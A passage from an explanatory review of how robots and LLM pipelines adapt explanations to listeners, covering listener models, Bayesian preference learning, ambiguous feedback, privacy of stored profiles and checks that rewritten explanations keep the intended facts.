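1. The robot observes feedback, such as a nod, a question, a frown or silence.
2. It updates its listener model, the stored estimate of what this person knows, prefers or can take in.
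3. It uses the model to choose the next part of the explanation, gives it and returns to step 1.

Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation*, use "cognitive adaptation" for monitoring the listener and "interactive adaptation" for the resulting changes in behaviour. Early systems mostly treated a listener's characteristics as fixed, for example by permanently labelling someone a beginner. Newer systems can revise the label while explaining.

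### SNAPE-PM, a program that explains a board game

*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (Robrecht-Hilbig, Kowalski and Kopp, 2026) describes a detailed version of the loop. Its program, SNAPE-PM, explains the board game Quarto in writing. In Quarto, the opponent picks the piece that a player has to place. The listener can click a positive or negative smiley after each message, type a question or do nothing.

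SNAPE-PM stores the rules in a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "Quarto has a strategy". Each fact is labelled with its complexity and the other facts a listener needs first. SNAPE-PM also estimates how well the current listener has understood each fact, and updates this estimate as the explanation goes on. It uses these estimates mainly to decide what to say.

The robot's program decides how to explain something based on four characteristics of the listener, each rated low, medium or high. It tracks these with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which evidence about one quantity also changes the estimates of others.

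| Characteristic | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Expertise in board games | Positive feedback |
| Mental load | Typing more slowly and deleting more than this person usually does |
| Attentiveness | Feedback of any kind |
| Cooperativeness | Typed questions |

The link between expertise and positive feedback comes from earlier experiments, in which people who considered themselves more expert gave more positive feedback. Negative feedback was unrelated to expertise. The network also links the characteristics to each other. For example, someone who asks questions must be paying attention, so evidence of cooperativeness raises the estimate of attentiveness.

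The third part of the program chooses the next message. It treats the explanation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of the possible situations, the moves available in each, and the probability and reward of each outcome. The reward depends on the listener's expected understanding. Because the probabilities and rewards change whenever the listener model does, the program sets up a new decision process each time the listener reacts. It solves each process with a tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves to find the most promising next move.

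The program can introduce a new fact, go deeper into one that it has already introduced, or answer a question. There are four ways to go deeper:

| Move | Example | Suits | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | It isn't you who picks your piece but your opponent. | Beginners | Little |
| Example | You could pick the big dark piece and pass it to your opponent. | Beginners | Much |
| Extra fact | The pieces are made of wood. | Experts | Little |
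| Comparison | In chess you choose your own piece, but here your opponent does. | Experts | Much |

### One turn, step by step

Suppose SNAPE-PM has just written that the opponent picks the next piece, and the listener clicks the negative smiley.

1. The program lowers its estimate of how well the listener has understood this fact.
2. The Bayesian network takes in the click. Any feedback is a sign of attention, so the estimate of attentiveness rises. There was no positive feedback and no typed question, so the estimates of expertise and cooperativeness do not rise.
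3. The program sets up a new decision process and leaves out moves that make no sense. It cannot answer a question that nobody has asked, or introduce the same fact as if it were new. It can still introduce another fact or go deeper into an old one, preferably one close in meaning to the last message.
4. The tree search compares the remaining moves. For a listener with little expertise, a paraphrase is likely to win. For an attentive expert, a comparison with chess has a better chance.
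5. The program displays the new message for five to eight seconds and waits for the next reaction.

The estimate of the listener's mental load limits how much a message can contain. At a load of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program can include two units of complexity, either one harder fact or two related easy ones.

Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues describe this as a choice of what to say and how to say it, but they separate the two differently from the working definition. A paraphrase changes only the delivery. The remark about wooden pieces changes the content because it adds a fact, and so does putting two facts into a message instead of one. The comparison changes only the delivery for chess players, who learn nothing new about chess from it, but it gives everyone else an additional fact. The characteristics that are supposed to control the "how" therefore also control some of the content.

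### Whether the larger listener model helps

The researchers tested SNAPE-PM online with 199 people, divided equally between three versions. The fixed version stated each fact once and accepted no feedback. A second version used feedback to update the estimates in the knowledge graph but kept the four characteristics constant. The full version updated both. Afterwards, participants judged 32 statements about Quarto, some of which described game situations and asked what to do.

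| | Fixed | Adapts to knowledge only | Adapts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 80 | 147 | 146 |
| General understanding, compared with fixed | – | p = 0.194 | p = 0.028 |
| Deep understanding, compared with fixed | – | p = 0.238 | p = 0.036 |

Only the full version produced significantly better understanding than the fixed one, and Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues take this as evidence for tracking more than knowledge. But the benefit of the four extra characteristics is unproven, because the two adaptive versions did not differ significantly from each other. One version can reach significance against the fixed one and the other narrowly miss it even if they are almost equally good. The published test statistics suggest something like this happened. If the groups were equally large and varied about equally, as the paper indicates, adapting to knowledge alone achieved about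 70 per cent of the full version's gain.

Even the gain over the fixed version may not come from adaptation. Participants with an adaptive version saw nearly twice as many messages. At five to eight seconds each, that is about 12 to 20 minutes of explanation instead of 7 to 11, and much of the extra time went to repeating facts. A fixed explanation that repeated every difficult fact might have done as well. To test this, researchers could record the explanation that the program adapted to one person and show it unchanged to someone else, so that both people spend the same time on an explanation adapted to only one of them.

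The constant values described a listener with fairly high expertise (0.75 out of 1), so the version that adapted only to knowledge may have treated beginners too much like experts. Any advantage of the full version could come partly from avoiding this bad guess rather than from following changes in the listener.

Participants found both adaptive versions more adaptive and easier to control than the fixed one, but less consistent. They also rated the full version as less structured (p = 0.046) and less relevant (p = 0.03) than the fixed one, though with 13 ratings, one or two differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Another reason may be that the program sometimes interpreted a question correctly but explained something else first, because it had calculated that the listener wasn't ready for the answer. The listener had no way of knowing this, and the researchers want future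 versions to explain such choices. SCIoI's *Consistent guidance, happier learners* describes a study of robot tutors that also challenges the assumption that adaptive technology automatically improves learning, and argues for balancing responsiveness with predictability.

The Quarto experiment used a program that explained a game, not a robot that explained its own behaviour. The rules of Quarto never change, so a designer can label each fact's complexity and prerequisites beforehand. But a library robot's reasons come from its log, and a program would have to label them within seconds. The robot would also need different evidence of mental load, since visitors talk to it instead of typing.

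An LLM could track the listener and adapt its explanations by reading the conversation so far, without a separate listener model. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues have not yet compared SNAPE-PM with such a system. They object that LLMs reason poorly and do not reliably report how they reached a decision. The first objection has weakened as models have improved. The second matters more here, because a designer can inspect SNAPE-PM's listener model to see why the system chose to explain something with a comparison.

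### The loop on real robots

Two experiments with robots in the room also gave mixed results. *SHIFT* (Groß, Richter and Wrede, 2025) proposes a framework that uses a listener's gaze, mental capacity and previous success at a task to assign them to one of six states, each with its own way of wording an instruction. For example, the robot tells an "engaged misinterpreter" what not to do as well as what to do.

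Groß, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks*, tested adaptive instructions with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and 30 people who prepared medicine for imaginary patients on a touchscreen. Half always heard a plain instruction such as "Crush the pill". The others heard versions chosen for their current state, such as "Do not break the pill, crush it", sometimes with a hesitant "mhm". Because breaking and crushing were the only options, even "Do not break the pill" told people what to do, so the versions differed in delivery but not in content.

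People who heard the adapted instructions made 86 errors, 23 per cent fewer than the 112 made by people who heard plain instructions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The adapted group also tended to react more slowly (p = 0.056). In the state the framework calls "distracted misinterpreter", the robot said only what not to do, and the error rate was higher than with plain instructions (38 against 35 per cent). Adapting delivery alone looks promising, but 15 people per group are too few to show whether it works.

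The study also shows how indirect a listener model can be. SHIFT treats mental capacity as a battery that runs down when the robot uses demanding sentences and recharges when it repeats the same kind of sentence. The listener's actual effort is not measured, so people who heard only plain instructions could never enter the state called "overwhelmed struggler", even if they felt overwhelmed.

In *Do You Follow?*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) had a Furhat robot, a talking head on a pedestal, present two paintings to each of 43 people. For one painting, the robot adapted to the listener's speech, gaze and head movements, and for the other it treated every reaction as positive. Sixty per cent preferred the adaptive presentation and 37 per cent preferred the other. After the adaptive presentation, people did better on general questions, such as the name of the painter, but worse on questions about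 details. In an experiment with a simpler robot presenter, Axelsson and Skantze (2019) found that adaptation made the robot more engaging but did not affect how much people remembered.

### Learning how someone likes to hear things

SNAPE-PM's search chooses facts and moves together. A proposal by Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026), in *Parametric User Abstractions for Controllable and Adaptive Explanation in Human–Robot Interaction*, separates them. The robot settles the content from its knowledge of the task and surroundings, and then consults a small set of numbers that describe how this person likes to receive explanations:

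x = g(c(s), φ(s), θ).

Here s is the current situation. From it, the robot extracts c(s), the kind of event that calls for an explanation, such as a delay or a failure, and φ(s), the content of the explanation. The listener's preferences are θ, and the program g turns these into the explanation x. In the paper's example, a robot librarian has stopped because of a chair in the aisle. For every listener, the content is that the chair blocks the path, and θ determines the form of the explanation.

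The preferences are of three kinds. Some concern single features, such as whether the person likes pictures. Others depend on the event, since someone may want to hear more about a failure than about a delay. The rest link features to each other, as when a person wants details only if a picture comes with them.

The robot learns each preference from yes-or-no feedback. It stores two numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is for an unknown probability. If y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the update is

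α ← α + y, β ← β + (1 − y),

and the best estimate of the preference is α / (α + β). Suppose the library robot wants to learn whether a visitor likes pictures with explanations. It starts from (1, 1), which makes all values equally plausible, and shows a picture three times:

| Feedback | α | β | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Yes | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Yes | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
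| No | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |

The robot can also tell from the two numbers how certain its estimate is. Both (3, 2) and (30, 20) give an estimate of 0.6, but the standard deviation is 0.20 for the first and only 0.07 for the second. Because the method gives old and new feedback equal weight, the estimate changes slowly once the robot has received a lot of feedback. If a visitor liked pictures 40 times in a row and then stopped liking them, it would take 40 refusals to bring the estimate back to 0.5. A designer could avoid this by giving old feedback less weight.

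To choose an explanation, the robot gives each candidate a score, which is the sum of what the three kinds of preference contribute, and takes the highest. The paper does not specify how to turn features into numbers, and an obvious choice fails. If a picture counts as 1 and no picture as 0, a visitor whose estimate for pictures is only 0.1 still gets one, because 0.1 is more than 0. Subtracting 0.5 from every estimate solves this. A picture then adds 0.1 for the visitor in the table. Suppose that the same visitor's estimate for detail is 0.3, which subtracts 0.2, but that a failure adds 0.15 to detailed explanations and the combination of detail and picture adds another 0.1:

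| Explanation after a failure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, no picture | 0 | 0 |
| Brief, with picture | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Detailed, no picture | −0.2 + 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Detailed, with picture | 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1 | 0.15 |

The robot chooses the detailed explanation with a picture, although this visitor usually dislikes detail. It removes any candidate explanation that breaks a safety or social rule before comparing scores. For example, a library could forbid loud speech in the reading room, whatever a visitor prefers.

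Deciding what to explain and deciding how to explain it are not fully separate if the more detailed version of an explanation adds facts. To keep the content fixed, a designer would have to set the level of detail in the step where the robot chooses the content.

Halilovic and colleagues present their method as a concept and have not tested it with users. Its main advantage is that anyone can read the listener model. An estimate of 0.6 for pictures is easy to check and correct, unlike the internal state of a neural network.

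### What "That didn't help" refers to

Both methods depend on feedback, which is often ambiguous. Suppose the library robot shows "A chair is in my way" on its screen, and the visitor says, "That didn't help." The visitor may have wanted a different reason, such as why the robot didn't take the back aisle, may have been unable to read the screen in bright sunlight, or may be annoyed about the wait. In machine learning, working out which of a system's choices led to the feedback it received is called the credit assignment problem.

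Some probabilities show what the robot can conclude. Suppose that before it explains, there is a 30 per cent chance that the content is wrong for this visitor and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that the delivery fails. Suppose also that the visitor complains if either goes wrong and only then. The chance of a complaint is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

After a complaint, the probability that the content was wrong rises to 0.30 / 0.44, or 68 per cent, and the probability that the delivery failed rises to 0.20 / 0.44, or 45 per cent. The two add up to more than 100 per cent because both may have gone wrong. The robot cannot determine from the complaint alone whether to change the content or the delivery.

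A robot that attributes a complaint to the wrong part of its explanation learns the wrong preference. The algorithm by Halilovic and colleagues updates the "relevant" preferences after each reaction but does not specify which ones those are. If the robot attributed three complaints about badly chosen reasons to the picture, the visitor's numbers would change from (3, 2) to (3, 5). The estimate would fall from 0.6 to below 0.4, and the robot would stop showing pictures to someone who likes them.

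COMPASS, a program described in *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. It chooses the level of detail, tone and format that an LLM should use when explaining a plan for a team of robots and people. It combines predictions of the user's attention and understanding with records of how often similar users accepted or rejected each option. In one worked example, the record for paragraphs goes from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 and 57, so the estimated acceptance rate drops from 77 to 38 per cent and the program switches to a numbered list. But users accepted or rejected whole explanations, so they may have disliked the tone or the choice of facts rather than the paragraph form.

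The robot presenter in the painting experiment could not tell whether people had failed to hear it, failed to understand it or disagreed with it. It treated every negative reaction as a lack of understanding and made several changes at once, speaking 10 per cent more slowly and presenting one fact fewer at a time. This increases the chance that one of the changes helps, but the robot never learns whether the person needed slower speech or less content.

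### Asking the listener

The robot can ask the listener what went wrong. A general question such as "Did you get that?", which the robot presenter used, only produces another yes or no. More specific questions separate the possible faults. "Could you read the screen?" is about delivery, and "Is there something else you'd like to know?" is about content. Visitors may also indicate the problem without being asked. "Sorry?" suggests that they did not hear, while "But why didn't you go round?" asks for another reason. SNAPE-PM cannot yet ask its listeners anything, but Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues want to add questions about understanding, expertise and mental load.

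However, questions can burden the listener. The robot presenter asked for feedback less than twice per person on average, but several participants said the adaptive presentation stressed them. One reported that being asked made him forget what the robot had just said.

Asking people what they prefer can also fail to improve an explanation. Vázquez and colleagues showed 32 people an explanation of a construction plan, asked which level of detail, tone and format they would prefer, and generated a second explanation to match. Participants rated these three aspects of both versions. Among the 13 without relevant expertise, 16 ratings went up, 13 went down and 10 stayed the same. Results were better for AI experts (21 up, 10 down) and worse for the four experts in finance and management (3 up, 7 down). One reason may be that people interpret these categories differently. Of the 19 participants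 whose first explanation was supposed to be detailed, 12 described it as a summary.

Asking people to compare two explanations avoids such labels, but it takes time. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) found that after 10 comparisons, people still preferred a standard method's explanations to those based on their own answers. After 30, they chose the explanations from the better of two learning methods 70.7 per cent of the time. Someone who uses a household robot every day might answer 30 questions over a few weeks, but a library visitor waiting for a book will not answer that many.

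### Changing one thing at a time

A robot can also find the fault by changing only the delivery or only the content. In the example with the screen, it could say the same sentence aloud. If the visitor is now satisfied, the reason was right and the screen was the problem. If the visitor complains again, and speech also had a 20 per cent chance of failing, the probability that the content is wrong rises from 68 to 91 per cent. The robot should then look for another reason. This calculation is slightly simplified, because hearing a sentence a second time can help in itself.

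Robots that learn from being pushed face a similar problem. A person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop also changes its height, speed and distance from the table, and the robot may wrongly infer that the person has preferences about all of these. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes a learning rule that assumes the person wants to change only one feature at a time. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), updating only the feature that changed most reduced this unintended learning. When an explanation fails, a robot could likewise attribute the failure only to the part that differed most from what had worked before with the same person.

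Sometimes a listener's reaction has a cause that the robot doesn't consider, as with the visitor who is annoyed about the wait. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) found that robots learned many wrong lessons if they updated after every correction, including corrections that no feature in their models could explain. If neither a different reason nor a different medium changes the listener's reaction, the robot should leave its listener model unchanged.

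Changing one thing at a time makes the robot learn faster, but it can make the current explanation worse. If a visitor is about to walk into the robot's path, the robot should change everything that might help, even though it won't know which change worked.

### Wrong first guesses

A robot has no feedback from a new visitor before its first explanation, so it starts with a guess. It can treat all options as equally good, which is what (1, 1) expresses. It can also start from other people's feedback, as COMPASS does when it pools feedback from all AI experts or all non-experts. Pooling helps if the groups differ and the visitor is in the right one. But a robot that assumes every older visitor wants slow, simple sentences will annoy many of them.

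A wrong guess does more harm the more firmly the robot holds it. Suppose the robot guesses that an engineer prefers technical terms. One refusal lowers the estimate to 0.5 if the robot starts from (2, 1), but it takes eight refusals if the robot starts from (9, 1). A guess based only on someone's profession or appearance should therefore start weak.

A robot may learn too slowly to correct even moderately bad starting values. When Groß and colleagues tested SHIFT's learning method on simulated listeners, it needed more than 50 rounds to do better than the rules they had written by hand. Few people will hear that many explanations from a library robot, so for occasional visitors, careful starting values probably matter more than a clever learning method, while a robot in someone's home has time to learn.

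Some wrong guesses also reinforce themselves. SNAPE-PM counts frequent feedback as a sign of attention, positive feedback as a sign of expertise and questions as a sign of cooperation. An expert who reads carefully without clicking therefore looks like an inattentive and uncooperative beginner. The program then paraphrases more, which bores the expert, who reacts even less. Similarly, if a robot wrongly estimates that a visitor dislikes pictures and never shows one, it gets no evidence to correct the estimate. It can get that evidence by occasionally trying the option it rates lower, when little depends on the explanation. An easily accessible button for "shorter" or "say it aloud" would be quicker, since visitors could correct the robot directly.

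*Personalising Explanations and Explaining Personalisation* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2024) warns against "over-personalising" explanations on the basis of unimportant characteristics. The robot needs evidence for each characteristic it uses, and each one it adds is another it could get wrong.

### What the robot keeps about people

A listener model is a record about a person, even if it contains only numbers. A strong preference for text over speech may reveal that someone is deaf, and a preference for large print may reveal that they see poorly. Low estimates of a person's understanding, stored over months, could suggest dementia. Someone who reads the profile can guess a diagnosis that the robot never recorded. In a library, the profile may also be linked to the books a person has asked for.

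The raw data can be more sensitive than the estimates. SNAPE-PM measures how fast people type and how much they delete. COMPASS assumes that a separate program can predict attention and understanding. Vázquez and colleagues mention eye-tracking and heart rate as possible sources of data, but people who ask a robot why it has stopped do not expect it to measure their heart rate.

How long the robot needs to keep an estimate depends on what the estimate describes. Estimates of mental load and attention concern the present conversation, so the robot can delete them when the visitor leaves. SNAPE-PM's network carries over only its last ten steps when it runs out of room, which shows that a program can follow such changes without a long history. Storing lasting needs, preferences and earlier explanations could spare people from repeating themselves. This works only if the robot recognises the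 person next time, which creates its own privacy problem. The library could instead put a few preferences on the visitor's library card, so the visitor carries the profile and decides when to use it.

A robot that pools feedback by group, as COMPASS does, doesn't need a separate history for each person. It still has to find out which group someone belongs to, and the pooled record of a small group may cover so few people that they can be recognised.

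Love and colleagues propose that robots explain their personalisation as well as their actions. In their example, a robot in an older person's home is asked why it recommended exercising now instead of in the evening. It replies that it thinks the person prefers the morning, and can add that they seem happier when they exercise then. The person can then correct the robot's assumption about their preference or the evidence behind it. Such explanations can also reveal biases, such as giving all older users less detail.

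This openness can conflict with privacy. If the library robot says aloud, "I'm keeping this short because you seem confused", everyone in the aisle can hear its estimate of the visitor. A carer who asks why a robot speaks so slowly to a patient may learn something the patient wanted to keep private. Love and colleagues therefore suggest that only certain users should receive explanations that involve protected information. The library robot could show the visitor the relevant entry on a phone or a private screen, with a way to change or delete it, instead of mentioning it in front of other people.

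## Systems that fix the content first and adapt it afterwards

SNAPE-PM, the program that explains a board game, chooses its facts and their form in a single search. A robot can do something similar by giving an LLM the log, the question and a description of the listener, and getting back a finished sentence. Alternatively, one program can produce a full explanation and another can adapt it to the listener. This takes more steps, but it leaves a record of the intended content before it was adapted.

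### One call for everything

*Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs* (Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols a hospital's geriatric unit and alerts the nurses when, for example, a patient has fallen. Nurses can ask why it did or didn't raise an alarm. Several LLM calls first summarise the last five minutes of the log, identify the topic and write a short profile of the nurse from earlier conversations. A final call then uses all of this to write the answer, deciding together which facts to include, how much detail to give and how to word it.

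The researchers recorded the robot's log for two months and then simulated questions from three types of user. Someone who had hardly used the robot received a long answer, and someone who had asked the same question a week earlier received a short one. A user returning after a month's holiday received a detailed answer that mentioned the earlier conversations. These answers look sensible, but there is no unadapted version to compare them with. If a short answer leaves out a reason, a designer can't tell whether the LLM omitted it because of the user's profile or by mistake.

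The robot guide dog in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* handles everything in a single call to a language model. Every two or three seconds, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, receives a list of obstacles and, in two of the three test conditions, the planned route. The model is instructed to use at most eight words. Twelve people followed the robot down a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the others wore eye masks.

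Two of the three sample explanations in the paper have nine words, so a prompt instruction does not reliably limit length. One of them ends with the advice to "continue forward safely", although the model had no route information in that condition. When the model did have the route, the robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there. The researchers do not say whether the LLM or the route data caused these errors. Both visually impaired participants said they trusted the comments because they sounded definite, which would make a false comment more dangerous.

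### A memory of what each person has heard

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* follows up on the hospital system and replaces the written profile with a memory for each person. The memory is a list of short statements, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". After each explanation, an LLM lists what the person has presumably learned from it, and the program adds these statements to the memory.

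Every statement has a date and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Statements with similar meanings have similar numbers. If a new statement is close enough to an old one, the new statement replaces the old one and the date is reset.

People forget what they have heard, so the program estimates the probability that a person still knows a statement:

P = e^(−λt).

t is the time since the person last heard it, and λ is the rate of forgetting, which a designer can set differently for young and older adults. If λ is 0.05 per day, P is e^(−0.35), or 0.70, after a week and e^(−1.5), or 0.22, after 30 days.

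The program puts this estimate into words for the LLM, for example that the user "very likely" knows something if P is above 0.9. It also combines P with how closely the statement matches the current topic, and uses the result to pick one of four instructions, which range from a complete explanation to a very short, one-sentence summary.

The formula leaves out how often someone has heard a fact. A nurse who has heard about blocked doors ten times gets the same estimate as one who has heard about them once, if both last heard about them on the same day. The estimate also starts at 1, which amounts to assuming that everyone understood the explanation when they first heard it.

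### Three ways to search the memory

Before it can use the memory, the robot has to find the statements that are relevant to the current explanation. The researchers compared three things that it could search with:

- **The question:** the program looks for statements similar to what the person asked, and a single LLM call writes the adapted explanation.
- **The log:** the program looks for statements similar to the relevant log entries, and again a single call writes the adapted explanation.
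- **The full explanation:** one LLM call writes a complete explanation, the program looks for statements similar to it, and another call shortens it. If the search finds nothing, the robot gives the complete explanation unchanged.

A question is a poor guide because it can have several answers. If someone asks "Why didn't you pick the apple?", the apple may have been out of reach or the robot may not have seen it. Likewise, if a library visitor asks "Why did you stop?", the search might find an old statement that the robot stops when its battery is low, which has nothing to do with the chair.

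The researchers tested the three searches on simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital robot. A simulated user asked about two topics and, a week or a month later, about one of them again or about a new one. A good system should shorten the explanation of a known topic and leave the explanation of a new one alone. The search ignores statements whose similarity falls below a threshold. With a middle threshold of 0.45 and a gap of one week, explanations became shorter by these amounts, averaged over 140 runs per figure:

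| Search with | Known topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 35% | 32% |
| The log | 46% | 26% |
| The full explanation | 39% | 2.5% |

Only the two-stage version clearly distinguished new topics from known ones. When the system searched with the question, it shortened explanations of new and known topics by almost the same amount, so users would have lost detail about things they had never heard of.

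The advantage seems to come from the better search rather than from the extra LLM call. With the threshold at zero, the LLM received the whole memory, and the two-stage version shortened explanations of new topics by 38 per cent and of known ones by 43 per cent. A single call also did better with a stricter threshold. Searching with the log at 0.55 shortened explanations of known topics by 30 per cent and of new ones by 6 per cent, a difference of 23 percentage points, compared with 36 for the two-stage version at 0.45. This is a reason to settle the content first, because once the robot has a full explanation, it can look up whether the person already knows the facts in it.

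The two-stage search still missed about half of the relevant statements at the middle threshold, so people would hear some things again unnecessarily. All the versions used GPT-4o mini, a small model already dated by 2026. The researchers read a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful, which they had expected because they gave the LLM only the causes and circumstances it needed. Nobody tested whether real users understood the shorter versions.

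### What the second stage removes

Because the second call has to decide which facts to keep, it adapts the content as well as the wording.

Suppose the library robot's full explanation is "A chair blocks the aisle. I may not push furniture, so I'm waiting for someone to move it." According to the robot's memory, the visitor heard about the rule a week ago, so the second stage shortens the explanation to "A chair blocks the aisle, so I'm waiting for someone to move it." A visitor who remembers the rule ends up with the same beliefs as they would from the full explanation. But if P is 0.70, there is a 30 per cent chance that the visitor has forgotten the rule, in which case the shorter version tells them less about why the robot is waiting.

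A designer could make this choice explicit by storing the full explanation as separate facts. A program would remove the facts that the visitor probably knows, and the LLM would word only the rest. The robot would then have a record of what it left out, so it could supply the rule immediately if the visitor asked why it didn't push the chair. The designer could also mark facts that the program must never remove, such as a warning that the robot is about to move.

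### An ontology that supplies the facts

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, whose robot inspected metal drive cases with a person, start from separate facts, which their ontology stores as triples such as "Plan X, is more expensive than, Plan Y". Fixed rules derive these facts before the LLM receives anything.

For the duration, number of tasks and cost, a program finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68 per cent of the runs. With 18 runs, this means 13 of them. A run is typical only if all three of its values lie within these ranges. The LLM later repeats that a plan is typical or atypical but does not help decide this.

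*Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) presents ACXON, an algorithm that retrieves the differences between two plans at one of three levels of specificity and joins them into a text. An LLM then rewrites the text.

In practice, the LLM still selects some of the content. At the highest level it removed 93 per cent of the words, which meant treating some statements as repetitive or unimportant without instructions on which ones matter. The results can also vary a great deal. For one of the 153 pairs of plans, the LLM cut 4,876 words to 941 and listed almost every difference as a bullet point. The new text scored −147 for readability, far worse than the original's −18.

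The LLM may also fill gaps in the facts with guesses. The ontology's text gives one plan's duration as 28.20, without a unit. In the printed example, the LLM writes "28.20 time units", which adds no information. If it had written "28.20 seconds", a reader would probably not have noticed that the unit was a guess.

### Why counting words cannot certify meaning

No human judges compared the rewritten texts with the originals. The researchers relied on cosine similarity, which averaged 0.79 at the highest level of detail. It compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of word i, the similarity is

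Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

Take the sentence "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y". The researchers' program ignores very common words, so suppose that it drops "is", "than" and "more". This leaves "plan" twice and "X", "Y" and "cheaper" once each. Two possible rewrites score as follows:

| Rewrite | Same meaning? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X | No | 1.00 |
| Plan Y costs more than Plan X | Yes | 0.86 |

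The true sentence scores (2 × 2 + 1 + 1) / 7, or 0.86, because "costs" has replaced "cheaper". If the program also ignores "not", "Plan X is not cheaper than Plan Y" gets a perfect score too. A high similarity shows that two texts are about the same things, but a robot could still have reversed every comparison.

Triples don't have this weakness, because "X, is cheaper than, Y" and "Y, is cheaper than, X" are different facts. Since the ontology already stores its content as triples, a program could compare the facts in the original with those in the rewritten text.

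### Checking the rewritten explanation

Such a check can be stated precisely. Let F be the set of facts that the robot chose to convey, M the facts in F that must survive, and G the facts that the rewritten text conveys. The program accepts the text if

M ⊆ G ⊆ F.

This means the text contains every essential fact and adds nothing new. In the library, F could consist of three facts: a chair blocks the aisle, the robot may not push furniture, and the robot could continue if somebody moved the chair. If the visitor already knows the rule about furniture, M contains only the other two facts.

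| Rewritten text | Result |
|---|---|
| "There's a chair in my way. If you moved it, I could go on." | Accepted. |
| "There's a chair in my way." | Rejected, because it doesn't tell the visitor how to help. |
| "Somebody left a chair in my way. If you moved it, I could go on." | Rejected, because the robot has no record of who put the chair there. |

Finding G is the difficult part because a program has to work out which facts a sentence conveys. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses an LLM for this. The system starts with a table that gives the importance, direction and value of each factor in a prediction, such as whether a student will pass an exam. One LLM call writes an explanation from the table. Another reads the explanation and fills in a form with the same three entries for each factor. A simple program compares the form with the table and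 sends any errors back for correction.

He and Martens deliberately took their 100 starting drafts from the weakest of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the check found errors in 30 of them at first and in 3 after two rounds of revision.

Polishing the style undid much of this progress. A version of the system with detailed advice on correcting errors ended with 9 faulty texts, but the number rose to 28 when He and Martens added an LLM agent to make the text flow better. The agent sometimes suggested grouping similar factors, so that they were no longer in order of importance, or reversing a factor's effect to fit common sense.

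LLMs also changed facts that were true but surprising. In one case, the table showed that a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the LLM wrote that it lowered the chance. A robot's reasons can also be surprising. If a planner chose one side of a table only because it ran out of time, an LLM may replace this with a more natural reason, such as an obstacle on the other side.

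The check makes mistakes. It rejected some texts that were arguably correct but used words such as "slightly" and "minor", which left the order of importance unclear. Having five different LLMs read each text and vote reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. The check also accepts vague wording because it counts a missing number as correct, so a text that says "many" instead of "22" passes. A designer who needs the number can include it in the list of facts that the text must keep.

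A different check tests whether somebody could recover the original from the explanation. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) applies it to mathematical formulas. An LLM explains a formula in words, and a separate call to the same model reconstructs the formula from those words alone. A program then evaluates both formulas on 200 sets of inputs and accepts the explanation if the largest difference between their results is small enough. If not, the LLM tries again with more detail, up to the highest of five levels.

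With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, 84 per cent of 250 runs passed, most of them at the second-lowest level. A robot's reasons are rarely formulas, but its explanation could still be checked if a second LLM used it to fill in a form and a program compared the form with the log. Passing would show only that the facts are in the text, because an explanation that only repeated the formula would also pass, even if no lay person could follow it.

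In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), an LLM explains what happens inside language models and then lists the claims in its own text. A program checks claims about quantities, such as which layer of the network was most active. The same LLM judges whether more abstract claims are plausible given the data, and fixed rules and a list of exact synonyms restrict its judgment. This would be a weak test for a robot's explanations, because a false reason can be plausible. The list of synonyms is more useful, because a program could use it to match "aisle" with "passage" without an LLM.

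A designer can limit what the second stage may do instead of looking for errors afterwards. The designer could allow it only to delete or reorder optional facts and replace words using an approved list. A program would enforce these limits, including any limit on length. The resulting text would be less fluent but would need less checking.

When a check rejects the adapted version, a two-stage robot can use the unadapted one instead. The visitor may then hear more than necessary, but only the content selected in the first stage. A system that selects and adapts content in a single call has no unadapted version to fall back on, so it has to try again.

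### Delay, cost and inherited errors

Extra stages take time, but the number of stages is a poor guide to how long an explanation takes:

| System | Time per explanation |
|---|---|
| Memory system, average over its tests | 3.9 seconds |
| Earlier hospital system, with one final call | 4 to 5 seconds |
| Ontology and LLM, informal measurement | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Formula explained and reconstructed, average per run | 316 seconds |

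These systems used different models and computers, so their times are not a fair comparison of the designs. The memory system's two-stage version processed more text than the single-call versions when it found something relevant in the memory, and less when it found nothing, because it then skipped the second stage. The total amount of text it processes therefore depends on how often people ask about things they already know.

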